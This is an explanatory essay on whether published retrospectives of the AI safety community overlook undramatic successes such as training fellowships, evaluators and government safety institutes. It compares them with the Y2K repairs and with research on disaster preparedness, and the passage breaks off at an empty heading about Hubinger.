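# Undramatic successes of the AI safety community and how their omission affects judgments of its record

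## The AI safety community, its strategy and the argument about missing successes

The AI safety community is the loose network of researchers, funders, organisations and forum writers who worked on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) before it was a mainstream concern. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) gives a history of the most serious form of that risk, which is harm from AI that matters morally at least as much as human extinction. Many members came from two movements that overlap with the community, effective altruism and rationalism. Effective altruists try to work out where money and careers do the most good. Rationalists, who formed around mailing lists and blogs, study how people can reason better, and they took up the dangers of AI early.

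Observers disagree about how well the AI safety community chose its projects. Critics tend to judge it by a few conspicuous decisions, such as its support for the companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Defenders often reply that this overlooks slower results, such as training programmes and government institutes that test AI models, and so makes the strategy look worse than it was.

The network has no formal membership, so it is often unclear who belongs to it. An engineer at Google DeepMind who works on making models reliable may never have read a rationalist blog. OpenAI's leaders shared the community's concern about advanced AI, but the community's main funder disagreed with their initial plan to distribute the technology widely. The standard for counting people as members should be the same for the staff of a testing institute that does well as for the founders of a company that does harm.

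### Growth since 2000

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He first wanted to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, but within a few years he came to think it was dangerous and began working on how to make it safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Yudkowsky started the forum LessWrong in 2009. The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a much larger readership.

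Money and academic interest followed. In 2016, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, the foundation Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area, machine-learning researchers published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened. The field still had only a few dozen full-time workers in 2017, compared with more than a thousand in 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

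*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives a more detailed count of about 1,100 full-time equivalents for 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author had estimated 400 in 2022. The figures are rough, because the author made an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The later count also covers more organisations, so some of the growth comes from better counting. The analysis puts non-technical growth at about 30% a year. Working back from 500 people in 2025 at that rate gives roughly 230 in 2022, more than double the 100 the author estimated at the time. The figures for the early years are even less reliable, because the author's model assumes that every organisation has always had its present staff. The model gives about 50 people for 2015, while a commenter who was around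 then remembers 30 at most. Even so, no plausible correction would remove the increase.

Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support newcomers to AI safety, estimate that about 2,000 people will go through AI safety research fellowships in 2026 and about 300 through other kinds of fellowship, according to 80,000 Hours. This yearly intake is about twice the field's entire workforce in 2025. The fellowships usually last a few months, and many fellows will not find a job in the field.

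### What the community set out to do

Members of the AI safety community never agreed on a single plan, but four aims recur in their writing. The oldest is to advance safety faster than capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. *AI the problem with solutions*, a chapter of an online book with a 2012 passage on the idea, calls this differential intellectual progress and defines it as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". The order matters because if researchers learn how to make superhuman AI safe before anyone learns how to build it, the first such system can be safe. By this standard, safety research can succeed and still make things worse, as when a project brings safety forward by one year and capabilities by two.

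Another aim is field-building, which means bringing people into AI safety and equipping them to work on it. Its fullest early statement was *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2016 by Holden Karnofsky, head of Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, defining it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He conceded that work on such a distant technology could easily prove futile, which was one of his reasons for investing in people. Even if the research he funded turned out to be useless, more technically able people would be thinking about the problem when it became urgent. His plans included "pipeline building", meaning fellowships and similar programmes. He also wanted leading AI researchers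 to take part. His staff had asked to talk with 35 researchers they had no strong ties to, looking especially for sceptics, and had spoken to 25.

The same foundation made the case for working with leading developers. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explained why the foundation had recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and why Karnofsky would join the board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, because the partnership would give it a part in OpenAI's approach to safety and make safety research more respectable elsewhere. It was looking for organisations in industry that were trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It based that assessment largely on the views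 of its technical advisers, and disclosed that two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI.

This is in tension with the wish to keep safety ahead of capabilities, since a developer qualified as a partner partly by advancing capabilities. Open Philanthropy argued that if transformative AI came early, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on risk. It promised to assess later whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, but this has proved hard to establish. In a forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one commenter wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is generally difficult to tell what difference a board member makes.

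The community turned to informing governments last, and hesitantly. In 2016, Karnofsky thought that regulation would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, because it might slow useful systems that posed little risk or drive research abroad. He was interested in funding institutions that could advise whether and when governments should step in, even if their advice for the foreseeable future was not to. Three of the 17 experts later interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, between March 2023 and February 2024, said that the community had underestimated public opinion and policy as routes to safety. By then governments had begun to act. 80,000 Hours now counts the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the signs that the field has grown.

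Two of these aims, field-building and informing governments, have results that are hard to date. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that much of its other work on AI was meant to build a field and a culture able to respond to many possible futures, and that it prioritised this over any particular line of research. Success would look like a few hundred competent people in useful jobs, some in organisations that did not exist when the grants were made.

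### How people judge the record

*Big Picture AI Safety* is partly a retrospective, meaning a published text that judges how the community's past decisions turned out. The interviewer asked only one question about the past, which was about big mistakes, and did not ask what had gone well. The summary lists seven themes that came up often in the answers, including insularity and support for the leading AI companies. Nobody from MIRI was interviewed, although many respondents criticised it. The list is therefore useful as a catalogue of complaints but is not a balanced record.

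In a text that assesses the community's record, an *entry* is one decision or result that the author counts for or against it, such as the 2017 grant to OpenAI. The *hit rate* is the share of entries that the author judges to be successes. If an author lists ten decisions and approves of three, the hit rate is 30%. Readers can come away with an impression of the hit rate even if the author doesn't calculate it.

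The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if the community had not acted. BlueDot Impact's introductory courses have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full time on AI safety. Many of them would have joined the field without a course. 80,000 Hours supposes, for illustration, that the courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to join, and so credits BlueDot with nearly 100 careers instead of nearly 1,000.

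The *sign* of an entry is whether its net effect was good or bad. Karnofsky wrote that it would be "easy to do harm while trying to do good" in this area. He gave the example of a publicity campaign that made AI risk widely known but might also fill the press with exaggeration and lead to bad regulation. Such a campaign would have a negative sign even though it met its goal.

### The argument in five premises

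The argument's conclusion is that the community's judgment was better than it appears in retrospectives. This conclusion depends on five premises, and each is open to doubt.

1. Undramatic results are missing from retrospectives. An undramatic success is a good result with no single date, no single author and no visible crisis, such as a trained workforce or a routine test. An author who goes through the past decision by decision can easily pass over it. Yet 80,000 Hours openly cites the growth of the workforce and the creation of government institutes as evidence that field-building works, so these results may be absent only from the accounts that critics write.

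2. The missing results are successes. Trained researchers and working institutes are things the community wanted, and it now has them. But a programme can fill every place without making the world any safer, and Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, went further in *Big Picture AI Safety* when he said that the community's track record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

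3. The community's strategy caused them. When Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, more than 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important influences on their path. Against this, powerful language models might have drawn people, money and ministers to the subject in any case, and 80,000 Hours itself attributes part of the field's growth to them.

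4. Counting them raises the hit rate. If the author who approved of three decisions out of ten had overlooked five successes, the corrected figure would be eight out of fifteen, or 53%. The trouble is that a fair search for quiet successes would also turn up quiet failures, projects that achieved little and closed without anyone remarking on it, and there may be more of those.

5. The hit rate is evidence about the community's judgment. Critics need this premise as much as defenders do, because a list of bad decisions tells against the people who made them only if results of this kind reveal how well they choose. Karnofsky, however, described his foundation's approach as "hits-based giving", in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes, and under such a policy a low hit rate is compatible with excellent judgment.

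## What published retrospectives count and what they leave out

The argument's first premise is that retrospectives leave out undramatic results. One way to check this is to look at five texts from 2024 to 2026: a set of interviews about the community's mistakes, two critical histories, a mixed assessment, and a post by a former sceptic who now thinks the community was right.

The four results used as test cases are research training programmes, independent organisations that evaluate AI models, government safety institutes, and dangerous-capability testing, which checks models for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping with cyberattacks. The five texts are a small, non-random selection, so they can show whether omissions occur and in what kind of text, but not how common they are.

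### Answers to a question about mistakes

The summary of *Big Picture AI Safety* groups the 17 experts' answers about the community's mistakes into themes, and one person could raise several.

| Complaint | Experts who raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Too much reliance on abstract theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Too insular | 8 |
| Poor communication with the wider world | 6 |
| The existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind is probably a bad thing | 5 |
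| Too little independent thinking | 4 |
| Too close to the leading AI companies | 3 |
| Calls for a pause in AI development are a mistake | 3 |
| Too little faith in public opinion and policy | 3 |

A low count does not mean the other experts disagreed, because the conversations covered different topics. The summary also omits some less common complaints.

The experts were asked about mistakes, so their answers show little about whether they valued training programmes or institutes. They could have called such work a mistake, but hardly anyone did. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, came closest. He thought the community was too inclined to seek power, and gave the recruitment of high-school students as one example. Adam Gleave wanted more testing of AI systems and more independent audits. These answers are weak evidence that the experts did not regard the four results as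 errors. The evidence is weakest for government institutes, which were still new when the interviews ended.

### Decisions that helped AI companies

The critical histories focus on the community's role in creating and funding AI companies. In *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* (2025), an essay for Palladium Magazine, Ben Landau-Taylor traced DeepMind's early money to rationalist circles. Peter Thiel, the first investor, was a donor to the Singularity Institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, the most important rationalist donor, also invested early. Landau-Taylor also cited Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

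He was equally critical of the community's turn to politics. He said the only policy most of its members agreed on was slowing AI down to buy time. He expected their lobbying to backfire, because once the US government believed that AI was the key to the future, it would develop AI for military purposes, as it had with other powerful technologies over the past hundred years. He also saw no reason to think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was coming soon.

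Some readers on LessWrong replied that Landau-Taylor had missed much of the community's work. One asked why the essay hardly mentioned safety research, which could make good use of any extra time. Another said that most policy organisations were not working towards a pause and more often sought things like transparency from developers and the groundwork for international agreements. If these readers are right, the essay makes the omission that defenders complain about. But they listed activities and aims, and including these would not necessarily have added any successes to the essay.

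In 2026, Ngo began publishing his own retrospective, a planned five-post series called *What just happened?* The first post covers some of the same ground and adds a complaint about how Open Philanthropy divided its money. In 2017 the foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI, almost $10 million to university groups and $3.75 million to MIRI, although rationalists had first made the case that AI was dangerous. Ngo thinks the foundation was following prestige. He also cites a report that OpenAI received only $133 million of the $1 billion its backers had pledged. If so, Open Philanthropy supplied more than a fifth of OpenAI's charitable funding.

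Wei Dai, an early contributor to LessWrong, objected that MIRI had been planning to build a self-improving AI with a small team, and that more money would have paid for the attempt. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. He added that the plan began with theoretical research, so it would have done little damage if it had failed.

Ngo does count some successes, all undramatic. He praises early theoretical work on how rational agents should make decisions. He also credits Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* with recruiting people who could think clearly about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. So a critic can notice slow, diffuse results and still leave out the ones that defenders usually mention.

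### Ngo's case that safety researchers sped up AI

Ngo's main charge, in the second post, is that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did a great deal to advance capabilities when they were meant to keep safety ahead of them. He argues that they justified much of this work as safety research.

Ngo's account of OpenAI begins with scaling, or training larger models with more data and computing power. The company's first GPT language model was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. Dario Amodei, who ran the safety team, then pushed for the larger GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly on the grounds that alignment researchers needed stronger models to work with. He led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. Before leaving OpenAI, he also released a paper on how performance improves with scale, which alerted academics to the possibility of human-level AI. Alignment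 researchers were divided about this strategy. Ngo understands that Paul Christiano opposed it inside OpenAI and that Geoffrey Irving supported it.

Another line of work led to ChatGPT. Christiano, Irving and their colleague Jan Leike had each proposed ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly. In practice, they engineered a simpler technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. Researchers first used RLHF to teach simple behaviour in toy environments, then applied it to language models in a series of papers that ended with InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

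By 2021 John Schulman, another OpenAI researcher, was working on WebGPT, which used a web browser to answer questions. He presented it as an alignment project because a model that can look things up should be more honest, and this apparently attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. ChatGPT kept WebGPT's question-and-answer format and, as Ngo understands it, much of its code. A researcher on the team around that time described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". Ngo regards ChatGPT's launch as one of the events that most accelerated AI, since it drew many billions of dollars into the field. Christiano denies that RLHF was very important for ChatGPT, and people still disagree about the technique's net effect.

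Ngo finds the same pattern at the other two companies. DeepMind paid relatively little attention to language models until Irving arrived from OpenAI and argued for them. In 2020 Irving helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot that used RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, has said that a real chatbot needed RLHF. Anthropic's first paper was about training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, which the company described as tackling alignment directly. Ngo thinks Anthropic was inventing such assistants to have something to align.

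Many researchers answered the worry that they were speeding up AI with an argument about overhangs. An *overhang* is a stock of unused resources, such as chips or money, that developers could suddenly apply to an AI system. If they build a system cheaply, they can quickly scale it up, and its abilities may jump before anyone is ready. Some researchers concluded that faster progress now was safer because it would use up the easy gains and leave less room for a jump later. Christiano, for example, wrote that he preferred a world in which training a transformative AI system cost $10 billion to one in which it cost $1 billion.

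Ngo thinks this reasoning is weak. Progress normally builds on earlier progress, so work done sooner allows more work later. The argument holds only if something else limits the pace once the easy gains are gone, and he says people tended to assume that the limit was whichever input they were not speeding up themselves. Together, they found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and even the arrival of foreign researchers in the US.

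Defenders of the argument fell back on the supply of hardware as the limit. Ngo replies that AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, though this is only suggestive, because spending can rise faster than the output of chips. His better reply concerns consistency. Christiano and others now take seriously the idea that AI could improve its own software so fast that capabilities would explode without more chips. If so, a shortage of hardware offers little protection, and work that people justified as reducing the hardware overhang has only brought the explosion closer. Ngo does not expect such an explosion himself.

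Ngo calls producing the opposite of one's stated goals *pessimization*. He explained to a reader that the word, like "optimizing", refers to a direction, not to reaching the worst possible outcome. He gives two causes. Individuals can easily bend arguments about counterfactuals, because the future might have gone many ways and they can choose the versions that justify what they already want to do. The community as a whole was afraid to criticise powerful people, so the boundary between alignment and capabilities eroded with little protest. Ngo includes himself in this criticism, and writes that closeness to money, prestige and power was a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

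He is not confident that faster AI has been bad for the world, because he does not think he can reason reliably about consequences on that scale. But he is confident that neither people who pessimize nor communities that fail to hold them accountable can be trusted with great power. He also thinks the community is repeating its mistakes. According to *did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a forum post that quotes part of his list, these include trusting Anthropic too much, as the community once trusted OpenAI, and building automated alignment researchers.

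Much of this rests on Ngo's memory or on what colleagues told him. He did not show the series to most of the people in it before publishing it, and he has since withdrawn a claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold back the paper on scale. The order of the projects is better supported than the motives behind them, because the projects produced papers.

Readers also questioned whether the outcomes justified his judgment. One suggested that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI was weak, and that drawing attention to powerful AI would inevitably lead some people to race towards it. If so, there may have been no better strategy.

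Another reader pointed out that people get almost no credit for restraint. He recalled a retreat in early 2023 at which his research group, ACS, discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as letting them write out their thinking. The group published none of these ideas, and it later struggled to keep people and raise money. Decisions like this are even harder to count than training programmes, because outsiders don't learn of them unless someone talks about them. Ngo does credit MIRI with a similar choice, its policy of keeping research private by default.

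### More favourable verdicts

*Have we already lost?* (April 2026), a series of posts, judges the community against its 2024 plan. As the author describes it, the plan was to gain time through voluntary commitments by AI developers, build AI systems that could do useful research, and turn that research into technical and political solutions. This meant investing in Anthropic, pushing talented people towards testing AI models, and developing safety techniques that worked on current systems. Testing was supposed to build political will and make the commitments workable, since a promise to stop at a dangerous level of capability requires a way to measure it. The author thinks the community largely carried out this plan. One reader objected that it was the plan of the people around Constellation, not of the whole field.

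Several things then went badly. The author helped write the blog post that first proposed the voluntary commitments, and now thinks companies are unlikely to keep them. AI advanced quickly, the more ambitious technical research did not produce major results, and the US administration openly opposed AI safety. The author also estimates that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, so little of the community exists independently of the company.

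*Have we already lost?* nevertheless answers no. Its third post gives several reasons for optimism, including the US public's distrust of AI, the quality of Anthropic's models and that improvised safety techniques have kept working on more capable models than some people expected. Another reason is that most of the government institutes and company safety teams of 2024 still exist, and many have grown. This is a low standard for success, and the post names nothing that the institutes have achieved.

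Dylan Matthews is more favorable in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He attended an effective altruist conference as a journalist in 2015 and came away worried that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting the movement from the world's poorest people. He now works for Coefficient Giving and thinks he was plainly wrong.

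Matthews's evidence is mostly about foresight and careers. Three people he met at the conference went on to do influential work. Chris Olah more or less founded the study of what happens inside neural networks, Amanda Askell shaped the personality of Anthropic's Claude, and Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, a technical safety organisation. Matthews also cites two forecasters from the community whose predictions for AI in 2025 were very accurate, except that they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. He mentions none of the four test cases, although he is defending the community and works for its largest funder.

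Undramatic successes come up in the replies to his post. A commenter called Henry doubted that the community had changed much. He thought any company trying to sell a reliable product would want to do the kind of work Redwood does, and that Australia might have considered a safety institute without the community's help. Another commenter answered with a list of results, including more and better-staffed government institutes, evaluators such as METR (which measures what AI models can do), and training programmes such as MATS and BlueDot.

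A third reader pointed out that these were intermediate steps, and that Henry had asked whether they reduced risk and whether they would have happened anyway. The commenter who had made the list partly agreed, but replied that AI had not yet been powerful enough to cause a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one yet.

### Where the four results appear

In the table, "mentioned" means that an author refers to a result without judging it. The entry for Ngo covers his first two posts. The table leaves out Landau-Taylor's essay because readers' complaints are not enough to show that it omitted something.

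| Retrospective | Training programmes | Evaluators | Government institutes | Dangerous-capability testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Big Picture AI Safety* | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned: one expert wants more testing in general |
| *What just happened?* | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent |
| *Have we already lost?* | Absent | Mentioned | Counted for | Mentioned |
| Matthews's post | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
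| Replies to Matthews | Counted for | Counted for | Counted for, though Henry doubts the community's influence | Mentioned as the evaluators' work |

None of these authors counts any of the four results against the community. Ngo comes closest, because he no longer thinks promoting the field broadly is defensible, a view that would rule out many training programmes. He gives Christiano and Irving only a little credit for leaving AI companies to work in government, since he sees this as a move from one kind of power to another. His entry may change, because he plans to discuss the community's approach to the US government in the final post.

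The first premise is partly true, since critics do tend to leave these results out. But Matthews leaves them out too, and *Have we already lost?* counts the institutes despite a long list of failures. The question each author set out to answer explains this better than the author's sympathies do. Matthews wanted to know whether the community's predictions had been right, and training programmes have no bearing on that. They did appear when a sceptic asked what the community had achieved.

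Someone who reads only the critics could miss these results, but they are easy to find elsewhere. 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving both cover some of them, and the blogger Scott Alexander published a list of achievements in 2023. Organisations that fund or promote such work have an interest in presenting it well, so their accounts are better evidence that the programmes and institutes exist than that they do any good.

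The five texts are also less independent than they look. Ngo is interviewed and also wrote a series, Matthews works for a foundation whose grants are part of the record, and *Have we already lost?* was written by someone who helped design one of the policies under review. All of these writers know the community well, so they are unlikely to have left things out because they didn't know about them.

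Adding the missing results would affect some verdicts more than others. *Have we already lost?* weighs reasons for hope against reasons for pessimism, so one more effective institution would add to the hopeful side. Ngo complains that influential people did the opposite of what they had promised and that the community let them. A long list of good training programmes would not answer that complaint. A defender would have to show that the researchers' reasons for scaling were sincere and sound, or that the community did hold them to account.

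## What makes a success undramatic and why such successes go unrecorded

An undramatic success has no single date or author and no visible crisis. There is no crisis to see either because the result is an intermediate product, such as a trained researcher, whose value depends on what happens next, or because the success prevented a harm, as when a levee holds back a flood. The AI safety workforce is a good example, because hundreds of people built it up over many years, with no completion date.

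A secret success differs from an undramatic one because it may have an exact date and a known author, and would make a good story if anyone told it. If the research group ACS did any good by keeping its ideas about language models private, that was a secret success until a member of the group described it. A popular project can also achieve very little. For example, a newsletter about AI risk might gain 100,000 readers over several years without any of them doing anything differently.

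Luck is harder to rule out. Suppose a county builds flood defences after a terrible year and then suffers less damage. The damage would probably have fallen anyway, because terrible years are rare. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) addresses this problem in estimating how well US government spending on disaster preparedness worked. Spending 1% more over two presidential terms at first appeared to reduce damage in the next term by 0.134%. The estimate fell to 0.106% after the paper accounted for earlier damage and relief spending, so about a fifth of the apparent benefit seems to have had other causes.

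### Four levels of success

People who disagree about whether a programme succeeded often mean different levels of success. Project Impact, which the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) started in the late 1990s to help communities prepare for disasters, illustrates four of them.

| Level | What it requires | Project Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Someone produces something | FEMA gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million |
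| Uptake | Other people use it | Local leaders and businesses took part, and participants told interviewers that they valued the programme |
| Changed decision | Someone acts differently because of it | A town strengthens a building that it would otherwise have left weak |
| Reduced harm | The world is safer for it | Supporters credited the programme with limiting the damage from an earthquake in Washington State in February 2001 |

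The evidence gets weaker further down the table. Anyone can check that FEMA paid the grants. The strengthened building only illustrates what a changed decision would look like. The claim about the earthquake depends on comparing the damage with what would have occurred without the programme, which nobody could observe. The Bush administration cancelled Project Impact on the day of the earthquake, before anyone could have known whether it had helped.

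The dispute under Dylan Matthews's post was partly about which level of success to count, since the list of achievements went only as far as adoption and Henry was asking about reduced harm.

### The Year 2000 computer problem

Before 2000, many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would have read the year 2000 as 1900. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste* reports estimates of about $300 billion to $500 billion for the worldwide cost of preparing. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked and others that they had been unnecessary, since either would explain why there were so few problems.

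The economist John Quiggin, one of the few who had predicted that little would happen, looked back 25 years later in *Y2K*. His strongest evidence is that schools, small businesses and entire countries that did little to prepare also had few problems. *Y2K Aftermath*, by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, called the low level of disruption outside the US "somewhat surprising".

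Defenders of the Y2K repairs have several explanations for why countries that did little came to no harm. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* argues that software patches went out worldwide, so people who did nothing still benefited from other people's work. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* points out that developing countries also depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to report their failures, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Each explanation is plausible, but together they could account for almost any such country, which makes it difficult to show that the repairs were unnecessary even if they were.

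Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports another defence. Stephen Horn, who chaired a congressional subcommittee, argued that the US government's $8 billion had been well spent because company boards, which would not have tolerated waste, had paid for similar work. The boards' spending shows only that they believed in the danger, and they could have been wrong for the same reasons as everyone else.

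The best evidence comes from programmers' work before the date, when they could set the clock forward on a test system and see what broke. One commenter on Quiggin's post, who wrote software for medical laboratories, remembered finding faults that would have affected companies serving millions of patients in Queensland. Another found no problems himself but said colleagues on his repair project found real ones. These are recollections from people who have reason to think their work mattered, but they describe specific faults.

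Quiggin agrees that critical systems needed repair. He objects to the effort spent on everything else, and recalls that a government organisation whose board he sat on was told to check even its microwave ovens. He thinks it would have been better in most cases to fix faults as they appeared, and notes that the official US report concluded the same about small businesses.

The repairs to critical systems were therefore probably an undramatic success, while some of the other spending was probably wasted. Nobody knows how much was wasted, because hardly anyone tried to find out. Slate notes that the Senate committee avoided looking deeply into whether the money was well spent, and that no other body had investigated it since. Quiggin found almost no serious research on the costs and benefits.

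This case adds a condition to the definition. A harm that did not occur should count as a success only if there is evidence, other than its absence, that it was coming. Test results can provide that evidence, because a fault that appears when someone sets a system's clock forward is real even if the new year then passes without problems.

Some people in the AI safety community have taken the Year 2000 repairs as a model. *Y2K Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a LessWrong post, expresses the hope that preventing a disaster from advanced AI will go more like the Year 2000 problem than like COVID. But the programmers who made those repairs knew the date of the danger and could reproduce the faults in advance. AI researchers can test whether a current model has a particular ability, but they cannot run a future system early to see whether it would cause a catastrophe.

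### Staffing work that became news

Work that attracts publicity only later is another hard case. Open Philanthropy helped pay for fellows with technical knowledge to work on AI policy in Washington, including in congressional offices. Few outsiders paid attention until October 2023, when Politico presented the fellowships as a way for billionaires to gain influence over AI policy.

The article made the fellowships famous, but it didn't change what the fellows had done. Any good they did came from many people giving advice over many months, so it would still be an undramatic success. Someone who looks back on 2023 is now more likely to remember the fellowships, but may remember them as a scandal and count them against the community without asking whether the advice was good.

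### Why prevention earns little credit

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), by the management researchers Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company. Repenning and Sterman had carried out more than a dozen case studies, in industries including semiconductors, chemicals and oil, to find out why companies so often fail to benefit from programmes meant to improve how they work.

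They explain that an hour spent on production increases output immediately, while the productivity gains from an hour of maintenance or training may take months to appear, or years in complex work such as product development. Managers who need more output therefore press their staff to work harder, and the staff find some of the time by neglecting maintenance, which raises output at once but causes damage later.

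*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* describes hypothetical managers who want six more hours of production a week from each worker. The workers find two hours by taking fewer breaks and the other four by cutting back on training and improvement. The managers see production rise by six hours' worth and conclude that pressure works three times as well as it really does. When neglected systems fail, the company rewards the people who rescue them. These people become senior managers and promote others like themselves. One project leader told the researchers that he or she had risen this way.

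The interviews show that this happens in some companies, but Repenning and Sterman did not measure how often prevention goes unrewarded. The AI safety community should also be less prone to the problem than a factory, since prevention is its purpose and its largest funder chose to invest in people years before the results could be known. The delay still matters, because people can react to a new company or a striking paper the week it appears, whereas a training course may have its main effect five years later, when a former student makes a good decision in a job that did not exist when the course ran.

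Healy and Malhotra measured rewards directly, using votes. They compared results across more than 3,000 US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Their question was whether the president's party did better in a county when the federal government had spent more there over the previous three years, either on relief after disasters or on preparing for them. In simplified form, their model was:

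vote share = county effect + year effect + *a* × damage + *b* × relief + *c* × preparedness + *d* × previous vote share + error

The county effect accounts for lasting differences between places, and the year effect accounts for national conditions such as the economy. Relief and preparedness are each measured as the natural logarithm of spending per person plus one dollar, so that a few very large payments do not dominate the result.

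Voters rewarded relief spending. In a version of the model that also included earlier preparedness spending, *b* was 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points. The estimate for preparedness, *c*, was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one presidential term and about $15 in the long run. These are averages, and an extra dollar would probably prevent less damage because governments tend to choose the most urgent projects first. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

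Healy and Malhotra also tested several explanations. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but collective relief such as clearing debris did not. Preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term won no votes either, so voters were probably not just crediting the wrong president. Larger projects did no better than small ones. Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, so they could not test whether voters had never heard about the spending.

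Later research suggests this may be a large part of the answer. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% would prioritize prevention and 20% relief. Respondents also rewarded political candidates more for spending on prevention than for spending on relief. Real ballot measures to fund prevention passed as often as other measures did, which suggests that support isn't limited to surveys, where it is easy to express. Another study, described in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), traced opposition to a lack of information or to misconceptions about the advantages of preparing.

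Lack of information is a weaker explanation for the AI safety community, because the people who write its retrospectives know it well. The finding about individual payments even suggests that a fellowship would be remembered, because it benefits hundreds of people personally. But Healy and Malhotra also suggest that voters may fail to reward preparedness because they cannot see how bad a disaster would have been without it. Experts have the same problem, since even someone who knows every AI safety organisation cannot see what would have happened without their work.

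People can overlook things simply because they are familiar. In *The Ethnography of Infrastructure* (1999), the sociologist Susan Leigh Star wrote that infrastructure is often "mundane to the point of boredom", and gave plugs, standards and bureaucratic forms as examples. People notice it when it stops working, as when a server goes down or a bridge washes out. *The Anthropological Study of Infrastructure* (2016), a summary of work on the subject, notes that this often repeated claim is open to dispute. It also includes Star's observation that members of a group take their own infrastructure for granted.

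That observation fits the community better than anything about voters does. A researcher may have entered the field through a fellowship, work in a grant-funded office and use a test that someone else designed, and think of all three as ordinary working conditions rather than as achievements. However, Star was proposing a way to study infrastructure and did not measure how much people overlook. Her idea also fits some results better than others. Fellowships advertise for applicants every year, so people notice them even when nothing has gone wrong, whereas few people think about how a grant reached a research group.

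### Reasons particular to the AI safety community

Grantmaking leaves outsiders little to see. A grantmaker may find a founder, improve the proposal and introduce the people who will run the project, but other people get the credit for the resulting organisation, whereas a successful researcher has a paper to show. One former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving describes the work as largely behind the scenes and says that even colleagues in the field may not know who made a good grant. The same person says that many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to discuss publicly. Readers cannot check this claim, though it may be true, and confidentiality hides bad grants as well as good ones.

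Some people also have reason to play down the community's part in a success. The commenter who listed achievements under Matthews's post wrote that effective altruism has a toxic brand in many places, so it is sometimes best if people do not connect a result with it. For example, a government institute that needs support from several political parties would gain little by advertising links to a controversial movement. The result is then public but the community's role is hidden, so a retrospective might praise the institute without crediting the community.

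### Hubinger's case for clear wins

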